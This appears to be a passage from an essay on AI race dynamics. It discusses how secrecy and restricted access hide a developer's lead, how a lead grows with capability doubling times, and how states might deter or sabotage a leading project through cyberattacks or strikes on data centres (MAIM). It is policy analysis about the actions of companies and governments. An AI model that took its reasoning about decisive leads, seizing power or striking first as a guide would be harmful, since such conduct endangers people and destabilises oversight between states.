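### Leads that outsiders cannot see

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, as METR found at Anthropic, so anyone who judges the race by public models alone is relying on old information.

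Bostrom illustrated how long such a lead can last with an example from cryptography. Academic researchers published two of the most important methods for exchanging secret messages in 1976 and 1978. The public learned much later that cryptographers working for the British government had known both since the early 1970s. Outsiders could not have measured that lead because they had nothing to test.

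The public gap between developers is accurate only if they all wait equally long before releasing a model, so that each is further along than it appears by the same amount. Suppose one company holds its models back for six months and its rival for one. If the first company appears seven weeks ahead, it is really about six and a half months ahead. Even if it appears seven weeks behind, it is really more than three months ahead.

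At a doubling time of one month, a seven-week lead gives a developer an advantage of 3 to 1 over its rivals, and a lead of six and a half months gives about 90 to 1. At a doubling time of one year, even the longer lead gives only about 1.5 to 1. Secrecy alone therefore does not make a lead decisive, but it can prevent rivals from noticing a lead that is about to become decisive.

Restricting access has a similar effect. A company might release a model to the public while allowing only its own staor a few customers to use its strongest abilities. This may be the responsible choice if the abilities are dangerous. It also means rivals can learn less from the public version about what the company, or a government working with it, can do.

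A company that holds a model back earns less and learns less from its customers. Grace doubted that the choice between selling and hoarding would usually be close. She pointed out that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power, even though writing made further progress much faster. AI developers with large bills for chips have even more reason to sell. They might stop selling once a model became more valuable to them as a researcher than as a product, and outsiders could then lose track of the leader's progress just as its lead began to grow.

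### Sabotage as a way to stop the leader

A rival that expects to lose the race can try to slow the leader down. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a powerful state might try to steal a foreign project and might destroy it if theft failed, especially if the host country could not retaliate. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on such threats to keep the peace.

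Rivals could respond to a bid for sole dominance with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. If every government expects this, none should think the attempt worthwhile. This kind of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on both sides already having the decisive weapon, MAIM is meant to work before anyone has it.

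The short leads in today's AI industry make some of this plausible. If a leader is only four months ahead, a rival only needs to delay it by four months to draw level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also sees some merit in the idea, because states that deter one another would both slow down instead of speeding up as they do in a race.

The paper warns, however, that deterrence could become unstable as defences improve. Developers will probably protect important projects better against hackers and other saboteurs, and AI may help them watch for intruders. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, the only remaining threat is to fire missiles at another country's data centres. A government might continue its project because it doubts that its rival would start a war over a computer program, and war would follow if it was wrong.

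When the lead is short, sabotage can also put the attacker ahead. If the leader is four months ahead and an attack sets it back six, the attacker is now two months in front. The attacker may say that it only wanted to stop a dangerous project, but the victim has every reason to think that it wanted to win, and to attack in turn. Sabotage preserves a balance only if the saboteur also holds back its own project and the victim has some way to check.

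Rivals would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Companies routinely train large models for commercial reasons, and the same model may write software, design drugs and find weaknesses in another country's computers. Drexler expected negotiators to have trouble drawing a line, and saboteurs would have the same trouble. They might attack a project that threatened nobody if they acted on suspicion, but a fast takeoff might be over before they had proof.

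The leader could try to avoid attack by promising to share what it built. Bostrom recalled that at the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share milking technology. An offer to share superintelligence would need stronger guarantees, such as foreign inspectors inside the leader's data centres from the start.

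Gubrud predicted in 1997 that states in a race for assemblers would have strong reasons to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to feel much the same pressure over AI, but hope that fear of being attacked will keep them all from trying to win. Both could be right at different times, because governments might hold back for years for fear of sabotage, then fight if one of them believes a rival is about to get too far ahead to stop.

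Attackers could locate a rival's project more easily in an AI race than in Gubrud's. An advanced AI project today needs large buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a microscopic replicator could be in any laboratory. AI projects would be harder to locate if better methods let developers do the same work with far fewer chips or spread it over many ordinary data centres. Knowing where a model was built would also be little help in destroying it once it was finished, because its owner could copy it to other sites before the first attack.
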